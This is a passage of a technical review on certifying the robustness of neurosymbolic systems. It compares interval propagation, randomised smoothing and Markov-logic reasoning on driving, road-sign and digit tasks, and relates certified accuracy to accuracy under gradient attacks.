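Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, a solver that verifies neural networks exactly. Marabou could not run on the complete system because it did not support softmax and some other operations, so they used it on the digit network alone. It took an average of 314 seconds per image over 100 images. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take 36 days, not counting the time needed to reason about sums.

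However, Marabou is only one exact verifier, and the experiments do not include α,β-CROWN, which can settle many cases that plain intervals cannot. The experiments show that intervals are much faster than two exact methods, but they do not show how much a method between intervals and exact verification could certify in a reasonable time.

### Dashcam images and two networks

For the driving rules, Manginas and colleagues used ROAD-R, a set of 22 annotated dashcam videos. They took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 in which the vehicle follows the rules, meaning that it is either moving with no red light or stopped car ahead, or standing still because of one. They set aside 20% of these frames for testing. Two six-layer networks, one for detecting objects and one for choosing the action, reached accuracies of 97.2% and 96.3%.

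The test set must have about 629 frames, and the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of frames if it has 628. The table also compares each ε with one brightness step in an 8-bit image, which is 1/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| ε | Share of one brightness step | Certified frames | Certified fraction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1/392 | 608 | 96.82% | 0.7 points |
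| 0.00005 | 1/78 | 582 | 92.68% | 1.0 points |
| 0.0001 | 1/39 | 519 | 82.64% | 1.5 points |
| 0.0005 | 1/8 | 39 | 6.21% | 1.0 points |
| 0.001 | 1/4 | 0 | 0% | |

The fall from 82.64% to 6.21% is far too large to be chance. In the last row, the result of 0 out of 628 means, with 95% confidence, that the method would certify less than about 0.5% of similar frames. The real uncertainty is larger throughout the table because frames from the same video are not independent samples. The data was also split by frame, so neighbouring frames can end up in both the training and test sets, and the networks may do worse on new videos.

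Even the largest perturbation here, ε = 0.001, is too small to turn one 8-bit image into another, because adjacent brightness levels are almost four times that far apart. The certificates therefore don't cover any change that someone could save in an ordinary image file of the same size. They can cover smaller changes that arise during processing, for example when software shrinks a large frame and averages several pixels into one. The car picture in the University of Pennsylvania slides uses ε = 8/255, which is 31 times the largest value here.

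Small changes add up over a whole image. Each frame has 3 × 240 × 320 = 230,400 values, so changing every value by ε gives a total change of √230,400 × ε = 480ε, measured as the square root of the summed squares. At ε = 0.001 this is 0.48, close to the radius of 0.50 at which Yang and colleagues certified 75.5% of their road-sign images. Their images, networks and method were different, but the comparison suggests that some certificates could cover a perturbation of this size.

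### What a certificate for the driving rules covers

The rules compare the two networks' outputs with each other, not with actual road conditions. If the detector misses a red light and the action network accelerates, p is close to 1 and the image can still be certified. The rules also never require the vehicle to accelerate, so a system that always brakes would satisfy them for every image and have a certified fraction of 100%.

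The published numbers seem to include mistakes of the second kind. The action network's accuracy of 96.3% means it was right on about 605 of the 628 frames, but 608 frames have a certificate at the smallest ε. If both figures refer to the same frames, at least three have a certificate even though the network chose the wrong action. The driving result is therefore a certified fraction, not a certified accuracy like the digit result.

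Frames in which the vehicle moves are also harder to certify than frames in which it stands still. If the vehicle should brake, brake only has to stay above 0.5, whatever the detector's output. If it should move, the lower bound on accelerate × (1 - red) × (1 - car), plus the lower bound on brake, has to exceed 0.5. If brake can drop to zero, the product of the lower bounds on accelerate, 1 - red and 1 - car must exceed 0.5, which takes about 0.8 for each if they are equal. Manginas and colleagues don't report the two kinds of frame separately.

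### Loose bounds or fragile networks?

The collapse between ε = 0.0001 and ε = 0.0005 could mean that a change of an eighth of a brightness step really can make most frames break the rules, or that the bounds become too loose to prove anything.

Several features of the experiment suggest that the bounds are loose. Manginas and colleagues trained both networks in the ordinary way, without a loss that keeps intervals narrow. Interval widths multiply from layer to layer. If each of six layers made them four times wider, a change of 0.001 in the pixels would become a possible change of about 4 in a score, since 4⁶ = 4,096. In a two-way softmax, losing a lead of 4 lowers confidence from 98% to 50%.

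The two networks also receive the same altered image. Interval propagation does not account for this, so it combines the worst output of the detector with the worst output of the action network, even if no single image produces both. Linear bounds, which auto_LiRPA can also compute, would account for the shared input. Manginas and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work and expect certified training to let their method handle substantially larger perturbations.

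Part of the collapse may reflect real fragility, because ordinary training does not protect a network against deliberate changes. Further tests on the 480 frames certified at ε = 0.0001 but not at ε = 0.0005 could help separate the two causes. An attack that finds a violation in one of these frames would show real fragility at the larger ε, while a certificate from a tighter method would show that the intervals were too loose. The experiment includes neither test, so 6.21% is only a lower limit on the share of test frames that are robust at that ε. Loose bounds seem more likely to have caused most of the collapse, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

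### Related work up to late 2026

As of October 2026, no published follow-up appears to have repeated the driving experiment with linear bounds or certified training. Newer work on probabilistic reasoning offers guaranteed bounds, but for the error from approximate compilation rather than from input perturbations. For formulas that take too much computation to compile exactly, AIhub describes two smaller circuits, one that gives a lower bound on the WMC and one that gives an upper bound.

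*DPNL* (2026) presents a search that can stop early. It tracks the total probability of the worlds it has not yet examined. The true answer is always at least the probability of the worlds where the rules are known to hold, and at most that amount plus the unexamined probability. In the driving example with p = 0.724, a search that began with braking would find that the rules hold in all those worlds, so p is between 0.7 and 1. Ruling out the worlds with acceleration and a red light, which have a probability of 0.18, would lower the upper bound to 0.82.

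These bounds are for one image with fixed network outputs, so they are not robustness certificates. The two ideas could be combined, because a lower bound on the probability of some satisfying worlds is also a lower bound on the total probability. If the probability of brake is at least 0.6 for every image in the perturbation set, the worlds with braking are enough to certify p > 0.5, and the verifier can skip the rest of the circuit.

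*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) concludes that adding a probabilistic circuit makes a system neither more nor less robust. This fits the digit experiment, where most of the loss came from reading the images. The paper also changes how the circuit combines the network's predictions, and the modified system withstands attacks better on several datasets.

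## Do logical rules raise the certified fraction?

In the digit experiment, each extra image lowered certified accuracy, because the sum depends on every digit. Rules can help more when several networks process the same image and their answers overlap. If one network detects stop signs and another detects octagons, the second can make up for a weak result from the first, because no other road sign is an octagon.

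Yang and colleagues built their road-sign system around this idea and call it a sensing-reasoning pipeline. Its sensors are neural networks that together output 25 probabilities, 12 for types of sign and 13 for attributes such as a triangular border, the colour red or the number 50. A Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical rules, then combines these probabilities.

### Bounding a network by adding noise

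Yang and colleagues do not use interval propagation for the sensors. They use randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output p(x) with its average over random noise:

g(x) = average of p(x + ξ)

The noise ξ adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose an attacker changes the image by at most r in ℓ2 distance, the root of the summed squares used earlier. For any such change η,

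Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) - r/σ) ≤ g(x + η) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The lower bound comes from the worst possible network, which outputs 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If x is on the first side at a distance d from the boundary, then g(x) = Φ(d/σ). Moving x straight towards the boundary by r reduces this to Φ((d - r)/σ), which equals the lower bound. The Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics shows that g cannot fall further for any other network with the same g(x).

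For example, if g(x) is 0.9 and σ is 0.25, then g stays above 0.61 for changes up to r = 0.25, but only above 0.24 for changes up to r = 0.5. More noise makes the bound fall more slowly, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

This method works for a network of any size or design because it only requires running the network. But researchers cannot compute g(x) exactly, so they estimate it from N noisy copies of the image.

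### Why a single classifier reaches a ceiling

Even if the network gets all N copies right, its true average might be slightly below 1. A network with an average of p gets all N copies right with probability p^N. At 99.9% confidence, the best possible lower bound on g(x) is therefore 0.001^(1/N). With 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81.

A single classifier keeps its answer as long as the lower bound stays above 0.5, which means up to a radius of σΦ⁻¹(g). With 100,000 copies, the radius can never exceed 3.81σ, however easy the image is:

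| Noise σ | Largest radius with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 |

Yang and colleagues do not give their number of copies, but *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used 100,000 for the same 12 types of road sign. That number would explain why, with noise of 0.12, the single classifier that Yang and colleagues use as a baseline has a certified accuracy of 87.1% at a radius of 0.25 and 0.0% at a radius of 0.50. A radius of 0.50 is above the ceiling for 100,000 copies, and reaching it would take about 450,000. The drop would therefore come from the number of copies, not from the classifier suddenly becoming fragile between the two radii.

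### Rules with weights

A Markov logic network gives every world a score of

exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in that world)

The probability of a statement such as "this is a stop sign" is then Z₁/Z₂, where Z₁ is the total score of the worlds in which the statement is true and Z₂ is the total score of all worlds. A world that breaks a rule is still possible but less likely. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the rule that every dog is an animal has a weight of 10.5, so breaking it makes a world about 36,000 times less likely.

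A sensor that outputs p likewise adds a weight of log(p/(1 - p)) to the worlds in which its variable is true. If there are no other rules, the network returns p unchanged.

In the published version of the paper, Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a stop-sign detector whose output could fall to 0.3 under attack, too low for a certificate. Two other detectors, for the word STOP and for an octagon, stay above 0.9. One rule is that the word STOP implies a stop sign, and another is that a stop sign implies an octagon. With strict rules, the calculation at the lower bounds is:

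- The worlds with a stop sign must also have an octagon, so their total is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
- The worlds without a stop sign must not have the word STOP, so their total is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.
- The probability of a stop sign is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79.

Yang and colleagues give 0.7 for this example, which weights of about 2.6 on both rules would produce. Either figure is enough for a certificate.

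The two rules have very different effects here. With only the rule that a stop sign implies an octagon, the probability would be 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7) = 0.28, slightly lower than without any rules. A rule that a sign implies an attribute can rule out the sign when the attribute is missing, but it can't confirm the sign. It can support the sign only indirectly, by making competing signs less likely.

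### A guarantee in two stages

Yang and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Use smoothing to bound each sensor's output for every altered image within the radius r.
2. Bound the output of the Markov logic network for every combination of sensor outputs within those bounds.

If the lower bound for the correct sign is above 0.5, the image counts towards certified accuracy. The method is sound if the first-stage bounds are correct, but it loses some information because the second stage, as in the driving system, includes combinations of outputs that no single altered image could produce.

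The first stage relies on random samples, so each of its bounds has a small chance of being wrong. Yang and colleagues want all 25 to be right with 99.9% confidence, so they allow each one a failure probability of

1 - 0.999^(1/25) = 0.00004

This formula assumes that the errors are independent. Dividing 0.001 by 25 gives almost the same number without that assumption. With 100,000 copies, the stricter requirement reduces the best possible Φ⁻¹(g) only from 3.81 to 3.72.

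### Certifying the rules is as hard as counting

Yang and colleagues prove that the second stage is hard in general by showing that a fast test for robustness could be used to compute probabilities, which is #P-hard.

Take any yes-or-no question about a world, and let Z₁ and Z₀ be the total scores of the worlds where the answer is yes and no. Now add a parameter β that multiplies the score of every "yes" world by e^β. The probability of "yes" becomes

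e^β Z₁ / (Z₀ + e^β Z₁)

As β grows, this probability rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest in the middle, where e^β = Z₀/Z₁. A robustness test determines whether a small change in β can move the probability by δ or more. Repeating the test with different values of δ measures how steep the curve is at one value of β, and repeating that for different values of β locates the steepest point. The value of β at that point gives Z₀/Z₁, and the original probability is 1/(1 + Z₀/Z₁).

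In the driving example, the rules held with probability 0.724. The steepest point would be at β = -0.96, because e^(-0.96) is about 0.276/0.724, which makes the last formula equal 0.724. The number of tests the procedure needs to estimate a probability with a relative error of at most ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε².

The proof rules out a method that is fast for every set of rules, unless counting is easy, but it does not rule out certifying small sets. Yang and colleagues assume that a separate routine can compute Z₁ and Z₂ exactly for any sensor outputs. The 25 sensors have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations of true and false, and certifying an image took 5.39 seconds.

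### Bounding a fraction with multipliers

A certificate needs the lowest value of Z₁/Z₂ over all sensor outputs within the bounds, not just its value for one set of outputs. Dividing the smallest possible Z₁ by the largest possible Z₂ can give a result that is far too low, because the two extremes may require different sensor outputs.

Even a single sensor without rules shows the problem. Suppose its output p is 0.9 and can range from 0.6 to 0.982. The odds, o = p/(1 - p), are then 9 and can range from 1.5 to 54. Here Z₁ = o and Z₂ = 1 + o. The smallest Z₁ is 1.5 and the largest Z₂ is 55, so the lower bound is 1.5/55 = 0.027, even though the output never falls below 0.6.

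Dividing the numerator and denominator by o before bounding them fixes this. The numerator becomes 1, and the denominator becomes 1 + 1/o, which is at most 1.667. The bound is then 1/1.667 = 0.6, which is exact.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm does this for many sensors at once. Let ε_i be the change in the logarithm of sensor i's odds, and choose a multiplier λ_i for each sensor. Then

ln(Z₁/Z₂) ≥ min over ε of (ln Z₁(ε) + sum of λ_i ε_i) - max over ε′ of (ln Z₂(ε′) + sum of λ_i ε′_i)

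The two sums cancel whenever ε = ε′, which holds for any real set of sensor outputs, so the bound is valid for every choice of multipliers. In the example, the bound is 0.027 at λ = 0 and 0.6 at λ = -1.

The multipliers also make the minimum and maximum easy to find. Sensor i adds λ_i ε_i to the exponent of a world in which its variable is false and (1 + λ_i)ε_i to one in which it is true. If λ_i is at least 0, neither term decreases as ε_i grows, and if λ_i is at most -1, neither term increases. In both cases the extremes lie at the ends of the sensor's range. If λ_i is between -1 and 0, the minimum can lie inside the range, so Yang and colleagues exclude those values. They search the remaining values on a grid or at random and keep the best bound. Stopping the search early makes the bound looser, but it remains sound. With several linked sensors, even the best multipliers generally don't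 give the exact minimum.

### What the rules added for road signs

These are the certified accuracies on the 3,888 test images, in percent:

| Noise σ | System | r = 0.12 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.50 | r = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Single classifier | 90.8 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.12 | With rules | 96.0 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 24.2 |
| 0.25 | Single classifier | 89.6 | 88.4 | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | With rules | 93.4 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 49.2 |
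| 0.50 | Single classifier | 84.0 | 80.2 | 73.2 | 61.7 |
| 0.50 | With rules | 89.3 | 85.4 | 75.5 | 62.5 |

The fairest comparison uses the best noise level for each system at each radius. The gain in certified fraction is then 5.2 points at a radius of 0.12 (from 90.8% to 96.0%), 2.6 points at 0.25, 2.3 points at 0.50 and 0.8 points at 1.00 (from 61.7% to 62.5%). The 0.8-point gain is about 31 images. If the two figures came from separate test sets, the standard error of their difference would be 1.1 points, so this gain could be due to chance, though the 5.2-point gain is too large for that.

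The best results come from different systems. The pipeline needs noise of 0.12 to reach 96.0% at the smallest radius and 0.50 to reach 62.5% at the largest.

The most striking differences in the table occur where the single classifier scores zero. Yang and colleagues present these as cases in which the pipeline stays robust even though its designer underestimated the attacker. But a designer who expected a radius of 1.00 would use noise of 0.50, and at that level the single classifier does nearly as well as the pipeline.

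### Can weak bounds add up to a certificate?

Rules can, in principle, get past the sampling ceiling because no individual sensor has to stay above 0.5. At a noise level of 0.12 and a radius of 0.50, a sensor that gets all of 100,000 copies right has a lower bound of 0.33. Suppose this is the bound for a stop-sign detector and for two attribute detectors, and that either attribute strictly implies a stop sign. The worlds with a stop sign have a total of 0.33. The worlds without one are allowed only if both attributes are also absent, so the probability is

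0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.52

Three bounds, none of them above one third, are together enough for a certificate.

This calculation treats "stop sign" as a separate yes-or-no question. If the image must show exactly one of two signs, and the other sign has two detectors of its own, the attack can also raise that sign's outputs to 0.67. The worlds with the stop sign then total 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.036, the worlds with the other sign total 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.301, and the stop sign's probability drops to 0.11. Without such a constraint, both signs could have a probability above 0.5, so passing the threshold would not by itself determine which sign the system reports.

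It is unclear how much of the table this effect explains. The calculation above needs rules in which attributes imply signs, but Yang and colleagues' appendix contains only rules in which signs imply attributes or attributes exclude each other.

The 24.2% at a noise level of 0.12 and a radius of 1.00 is even harder to explain. At these settings, even a sensor that is correct on all 100,000 copies has a lower bound of about 0.000002, and the upper bound for a wrong sign is close to 1. Such bounds contain almost no information about the image. Raising the lower bound to 0.1 would take more than ten trillion copies, too many to process in 5.39 seconds. Yang and colleagues attribute the baseline's zeros to its loose statistical test, but the pipeline's sensors depend on the same kind of test. Unless the experiment differed from the published description, the 24.2% seems too high, though the comparison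 of best results does not depend on it.

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to images of ten five-letter words, adding networks to recognize the individual letters, and the results followed a more plausible pattern. At a noise level of 0.12, the pipeline certified nothing at a radius of 1.00. The rules raised the best certified accuracy from 58.2% to 95.0% at a radius of 0.12, and from 2.6% to 6.4% at a radius of 1.00.

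### When rules do harm

A rule also spreads errors, because a wrong attribute can push the system away from the right answer. Yang and colleagues tested this on photographs of 18 kinds of primate, with seven more networks for groups such as apes and monkeys. One type of rule states which group an animal belongs to, and the other states which categories exclude each other. These are the percentages of predictions that were provably correct with noise and radius both at 0.12:

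| Rules | 10% of sensors attacked | 50% of sensors attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| Groups only | 79.1 | 48.7 |
| Exclusions only | 70.2 | 43.2 |
| Both | 88.5 | 62.4 |

With half the sensors under attack, using either type of rule alone was worse than using no rules. Even 50% is a mild assumption, because all the networks normally receive the same image, so altering it affects them all.

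The rules also made some wrong answers provably stable. With noise and radius both at 0.50 and 10% of the sensors attacked, 94.5% of predictions were certified, but only 82.9% were both certified and correct, so 11.6% were certified but wrong. Without rules, the certified percentage and the certified-and-correct percentage were both 47.6%.

Even correct rules help only if they separate the right answer from the wrong one. Yang and colleagues point out that yield signs and construction signs are both triangular. If an attack completely fools the sign classifier, detecting a triangle doesn't reveal which of the two signs is present.

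They also tested rules with no real meaning by randomly assigning made-up attributes to the classes of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Certified accuracy changed by between -1.2 and +2.3 points, with gains at most radii. Small improvements can therefore come from the redundancy of extra outputs, even when the rules contain no knowledge about the world.

### Text, with the attack in the wrong place

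Yang and colleagues' other main experiment uses news articles about nine companies. Networks based on the language model BERT extract a company's share price, its percentage change, and whether it rose or fell. The rules require these to agree, so a price that goes from 100 to 110 must come with a rise of 10%.

| Reduction in each network's top confidence | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
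| 0.1 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.9 | 38.4% | 58.8% |

The rules help a lot at the largest reduction, but the certificates are not end-to-end. Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify the language networks, so they perturbed the networks' outputs instead of the text. The experiment doesn't show how many words would have to change to cause a reduction of 0.9, and one could conceivably be enough.

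The assumed attack is also limited because it lowers a network's confidence in its first choice without raising its confidence in any alternative. A network with 0.99 confidence in an answer can lose 0.5 and still rank that answer first, which probably explains why the system without rules did so well in the middle row.

### CARE: smoothing the whole pipeline

Zhang and colleagues' system, CARE, uses a simpler way to get a guarantee. It treats the sensors and the reasoning together as one classifier, runs that classifier on noisy copies of the image, and takes the most common answer. If the lower bound on that answer's share is p, the answer provably stays the same within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), with 99.9% confidence.

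The reasoning then doesn't have to be certified separately, so it no longer matters that certifying it is #P-hard. CARE can even replace exact reasoning with an approximation. It trains a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between related statements, to imitate a Markov logic network. The computation grows in proportion to the number of links, which lets CARE handle 1,590 rules about 50 kinds of animal. The certificate covers the final answer whether or not the approximation is accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer obeys the rules.

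Smoothing everything together reintroduces the sampling ceiling. With noise of 0.12, CARE's certified accuracy is zero from a radius of 0.50 onwards, for both words and road signs. The animal experiment used 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which puts the ceiling at 3.2σ, or 0.80 with noise of 0.25. At that noise level, CARE certified 75.0% of the photographs at a radius of 0.80 and none at 1.00, so it must have labelled all 10,000 copies correctly for each photograph certified at 0.80.

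The table compares CARE with the strongest competing system at the radii that Zhang and colleagues highlight:

| Task | Test items | Radius | Best competitor | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kinds of animal | 500 | 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| 50 five-letter words | 500 | 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| 12 road signs | 486 | 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 615 | 7 changed features | 53.8% | 54.5% |

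The gains are very large for animals and words but negligible for road signs and PDF files. For road signs, the difference is about five images. For PDF files, Zhang and colleagues report an improvement from 22.6% to 54.5%, but in their own results a single network trained on the same extra labels without any rules reaches 53.8%, so the labels account for almost all of the improvement.

The rules help so much with words partly because any three letters and their positions are enough to identify one of the 50 words. The competing systems also left more room for improvement. Even without an attack (radius zero), their best accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 97.2% for CARE. Much of the gain in certified accuracy is therefore a gain in ordinary accuracy. The road-sign classifiers were already right on up to 99.4% of unaltered images, which left little for the rules to correct.

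### Rules or just more detectors?

CARE uses many more networks than a single classifier, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the number of networks alone explains the gain. For animals at a radius of 2.0 and noise of 1.00, certified accuracy rose with the number of attribute detectors and their rules:

| Extra detectors | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 29.2% |
| 30 | 40.8% |
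| 50 | 49.0% |
| 70 | 57.8% |
| All | 61.0% |

Adding ordinary animal classifiers did not have this effect. Increasing an ensemble from 3 to 30 networks improved its certified accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. So the benefit depends much more on what the extra networks detect than on how many there are.

A second test kept the detectors and replaced the graph neural network with a linear classifier. At a radius of 0.80 and noise of 0.25, certified accuracy fell from 75.0% to 60.4%. This is some evidence that the reasoning matters, but the graph neural network could also have done better because it is more flexible than a linear classifier and learns from the correct labels. Testing an equally flexible network without the rules would separate the two explanations, but the experiments do not include one.

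### From a single answer to a set of answers

*COLEP* (2024) also combines learning and reasoning, but it outputs a certified prediction set, a list of possible labels for the image. It uses probabilistic circuits, which are related to the arithmetic circuits in the driving system, to compute how likely each class is after reasoning. It then bounds these likelihoods under perturbation and uses the bounds to build the set.

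The method uses conformal prediction, which chooses the length of each list using a separate set of labelled examples, so that the list contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. That probability is an average over inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular list contains the correct label. A list can also meet the guarantee by being long, since a list of all 12 road signs would always contain the correct label. The result is therefore not directly comparable with certified accuracy, and a fair evaluation has to report both how long the lists are and how often they contain the correct label.

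## How does the certified fraction compare with accuracy under attack?

A certificate covers every input in a perturbation set. An attack searches the set for one input that makes the program fail. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds no such input. Attacks usually take much less computation than proofs, and they work on networks too large to verify.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the program's loss fastest, then moves it back into the perturbation set if it has left. The attack runs for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points. AutoAttack, a stronger suite, combines two improved versions of PGD, both called APGD, with two other attacks.

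### Four percentages in a fixed order

For a deterministic program and a sound verifier,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary accuracy

An input with a certificate has no violation in its perturbation set, so it is truly robust. Every attack on a truly robust input fails, because an attack may only use points from that set. An input can survive an attack only if the program gets the unaltered version right, since that version is also in the set.

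The order holds only if all four percentages use the same trained model, test inputs, perturbation set and criterion of correctness. For the last step, the evaluator must also count an input as a failure if the program gets it wrong before any attack. Otherwise an attack that happened to correct a mistake would count in the program's favour.

Suppose a program classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, 75 of them survive an attack, and a verifier certifies 60:

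| Group | Inputs | Truly robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 | no |
| Correct, but the attack succeeded | 15 | no |
| Survived the attack, but no certificate | 15 | unknown |
| Certified | 60 | yes |

True robust accuracy is between the certified fraction of 60% and the 75% accuracy under attack. Among the 15 undecided inputs, the verifier was too loose to certify those that are robust, and the attack was too weak to break those that are not. The midpoint of 67.5% is not a justified estimate, because nothing suggests that the undecided inputs split evenly. Settling each one requires a tighter verifier or a stronger attack.

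Stronger attacks find more failures. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD changed the network's prediction for 3,148 of them. APGD changed it for 3,342, including those 3,148, so at least 194 of the images that survived PGD were not robust. Both attacks targeted correct and incorrect predictions alike, so the 66.6% of images that survived both is a share of stable predictions and could be higher than the network's ordinary accuracy.

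An attack can also be weak because it targets the wrong model. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests the PatchCleanser defence against a patch covering 2.4% of a traffic sign. PatchCleanser classifies masked copies of an image. With one ordinarily trained network, it certified only 1.7% of the images, although 72.8% survived the attack. Training the network on masked images raised the certified accuracy by 51.8 points, to 53.5%, but the accuracy under attack by only 8.1 points, to 80.9%. The gap of 27.4 points between them probably overstates how loose the certificates are, because the patch was designed to fool the undefended network. A patch designed to defeat the defence might succeed more often.

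### Where the order needs more care

With randomised smoothing, a few certificates may be false, so certified accuracy can exceed true robust accuracy, and an attack can occasionally succeed on a certified image.

These certificates also apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, so an attack on that network alone tests a different model. *CEAR* (2026), which smooths ensembles of five networks, measures certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier and runs part of AutoAttack as a separate experiment, using two measures of perturbation size. The difference between the two results is meaningful only where the classifier, the measure of perturbation size and the radius all match.

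For boxes of starting states, the certified fraction cannot exceed accuracy under attack if both are measured as shares of boxes, because a certified box contains no violation for an attack to find. But a single violation makes a whole box fail, so the share of boxes that survive an attack can be lower than the share of safe inputs. In the small program with ten boxes, a perfect attack would break eight and leave 20%, which equals the certified volume, while 25% of the inputs are safe.

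Likewise, a share of symbolic trajectories is comparable only with another share of trajectories. As the ten-box example showed, it can exceed the share of safe inputs, so someone who compared it with the result of random sampling might wrongly conclude that the verifier was wrong.

The comparison also depends on the criterion being certified. In Manginas and colleagues' driving experiment, a wrong action can still satisfy the rules, so the certified fraction is not necessarily lower than ordinary accuracy.

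### How a branch misleads a gradient attack

Yang and Chaudhuri's small program uses the network y = 0.4x and returns z = x + 10 if y ≤ 1 and z = x - 5 otherwise. A run is safe if z ≤ 1. Suppose an attacker starts at x = 3 and may change x by at most 1.

At x = 3, y is 1.2, so the program takes the second branch, where z = x - 5 = -2. The attacker wants to raise z. The gradient of z on this branch is 1, so PGD increases x to its limit of 4. There z is -1, which is still safe, so the attack finds no violation.

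But at x = 2.2, y is 0.88, so the program takes the first branch and z is 12.2. Every x from 2 to 2.5, a quarter of the perturbation set, violates the assertion. The gradient doesn't show this because it describes only the branch the program is currently on. A small change to y has no effect on z until y crosses 1, where z jumps by 15.

Starting from random points helps, but taking more steps does not, since every starting point above 2.5 leads to x = 4. One random start lands on a violation with probability 0.25, and ten starts find at least one with probability 1 - 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. This works because there is only one input. If the unsafe branch required ten independent inputs all to lie in the lowest quarter of their ranges, a random start would succeed about once in a million tries.

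An attacker who can read the code can do better by attacking the guard first. The gradient of y is 0.4, so the attacker lowers y by lowering x, and at x = 2 the program takes the first branch and fails. In a program with a loop, the attacker may have to try many combinations of branches. Interval propagation finds the failure directly in this example. For x in [2, 4], y is in [0.8, 1.6], so both branches are possible, and the bounds on z in the first branch are [12, 14].

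Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients hide its weaknesses. One way to check for it is to add an attack that does not use gradients, such as Square, AutoAttack's random-search attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the full AutoAttack suite found no failures that APGD had missed on the networks tested, which suggests that their gradients were informative. The same check is more likely to find new failures in a program with branches.

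### Attacks on Scallop programs

Programs whose symbolic part computes probabilities are easier to attack using gradients, because their outputs change smoothly. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) attacked programs written in Scallop, a language that adds probabilities to logical rules and lets gradients pass through them. To save computation, Scallop considers only the k most likely ways of deriving each answer. For example, two digits can add up to 2 as 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, and with k = 1 Scallop would use only the most likely of these.

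In each task, Richards and colleagues gave a purely neural model and several Scallop models the same type of base network. The neural model replaced the symbolic program with learned layers. The tasks were:

- adding up the handwritten digits in two, three or five images
- counting how many of those images show a 3 or a 4
- classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, where the Scallop models first predict 11 concepts such as "has wheels"
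- identifying plants from the shape, margin and texture of their leaves
- Pathfinder, which asks whether a path connects two dots in an image
- recognising spoken words, where the Scallop models first predict speech sounds

The attacker knew the whole model, including the symbolic part. Richards and colleagues report the attack's success as a share of the original accuracy:

success rate = (acc - acc_adv) / acc

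where acc is ordinary accuracy and acc_adv is accuracy under attack. Rearranging gives

acc_adv = acc × (1 - success rate)

For example, the neural model that counts 3s and 4s in five images has an accuracy of 97.5%, and the attack's success rate is 31.4%. Its accuracy under attack is therefore 0.975 × (1 − 0.314), or 66.9%. The table converts all the results this way. The ranges cover Scallop models with different values of k, and the budget is the largest change allowed to any input value.

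| Task | Budget | Steps | Ordinary: neural | Ordinary: Scallop | Under attack: neural | Under attack: Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 2 images | 0.03 | 100 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 90.5% | 93.8-94.2% |
| Sum, 3 images | 0.03 | 100 | 97.5% | 97.8% | 79.9% | 91.2-91.3% |
| Sum, 5 images | 0.03 | 100 | 28.3% | 96.3-96.8% | 0.3% | 85.9-86.3% |
| Count, 2 images | 0.03 | 100 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 94.0% | 95.7-96.1% |
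| Count, 3 images | 0.03 | 100 | 98.8% | 98.7-98.9% | 88.9% | 94.0-94.3% |
| Count, 5 images | 0.03 | 100 | 97.5% | 98.1-98.5% | 66.9% | 89.3-91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 100 | 77.2% | 70.8-71.5% | 2.2% | 1.9-4.1% |
| Leaves | 0.007 | 200 | 86.3% | 80.9-85.0% | 34.5% | 18.2-26.0% |
| Pathfinder | 0.03 | 10 | 72.6% | 72.7-73.4% | 20.8% | 0.7-2.1% |
| Spoken words | 0.001 | 200 | 86.2% | 84.8-87.7% | 29.0% | 11.1-16.2% |

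The Scallop models did better under attack than the neural models on all the digit tasks and worse on leaves, Pathfinder and speech. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of model got almost nothing right under attack. Richards and colleagues write that the neural model has the higher accuracy under attack there, but in the converted figures three of the four Scallop models were slightly ahead. The rows are not comparable because the budgets differ. For leaves, Richards and colleagues lowered the budget after finding that every attack succeeded at 0.03.

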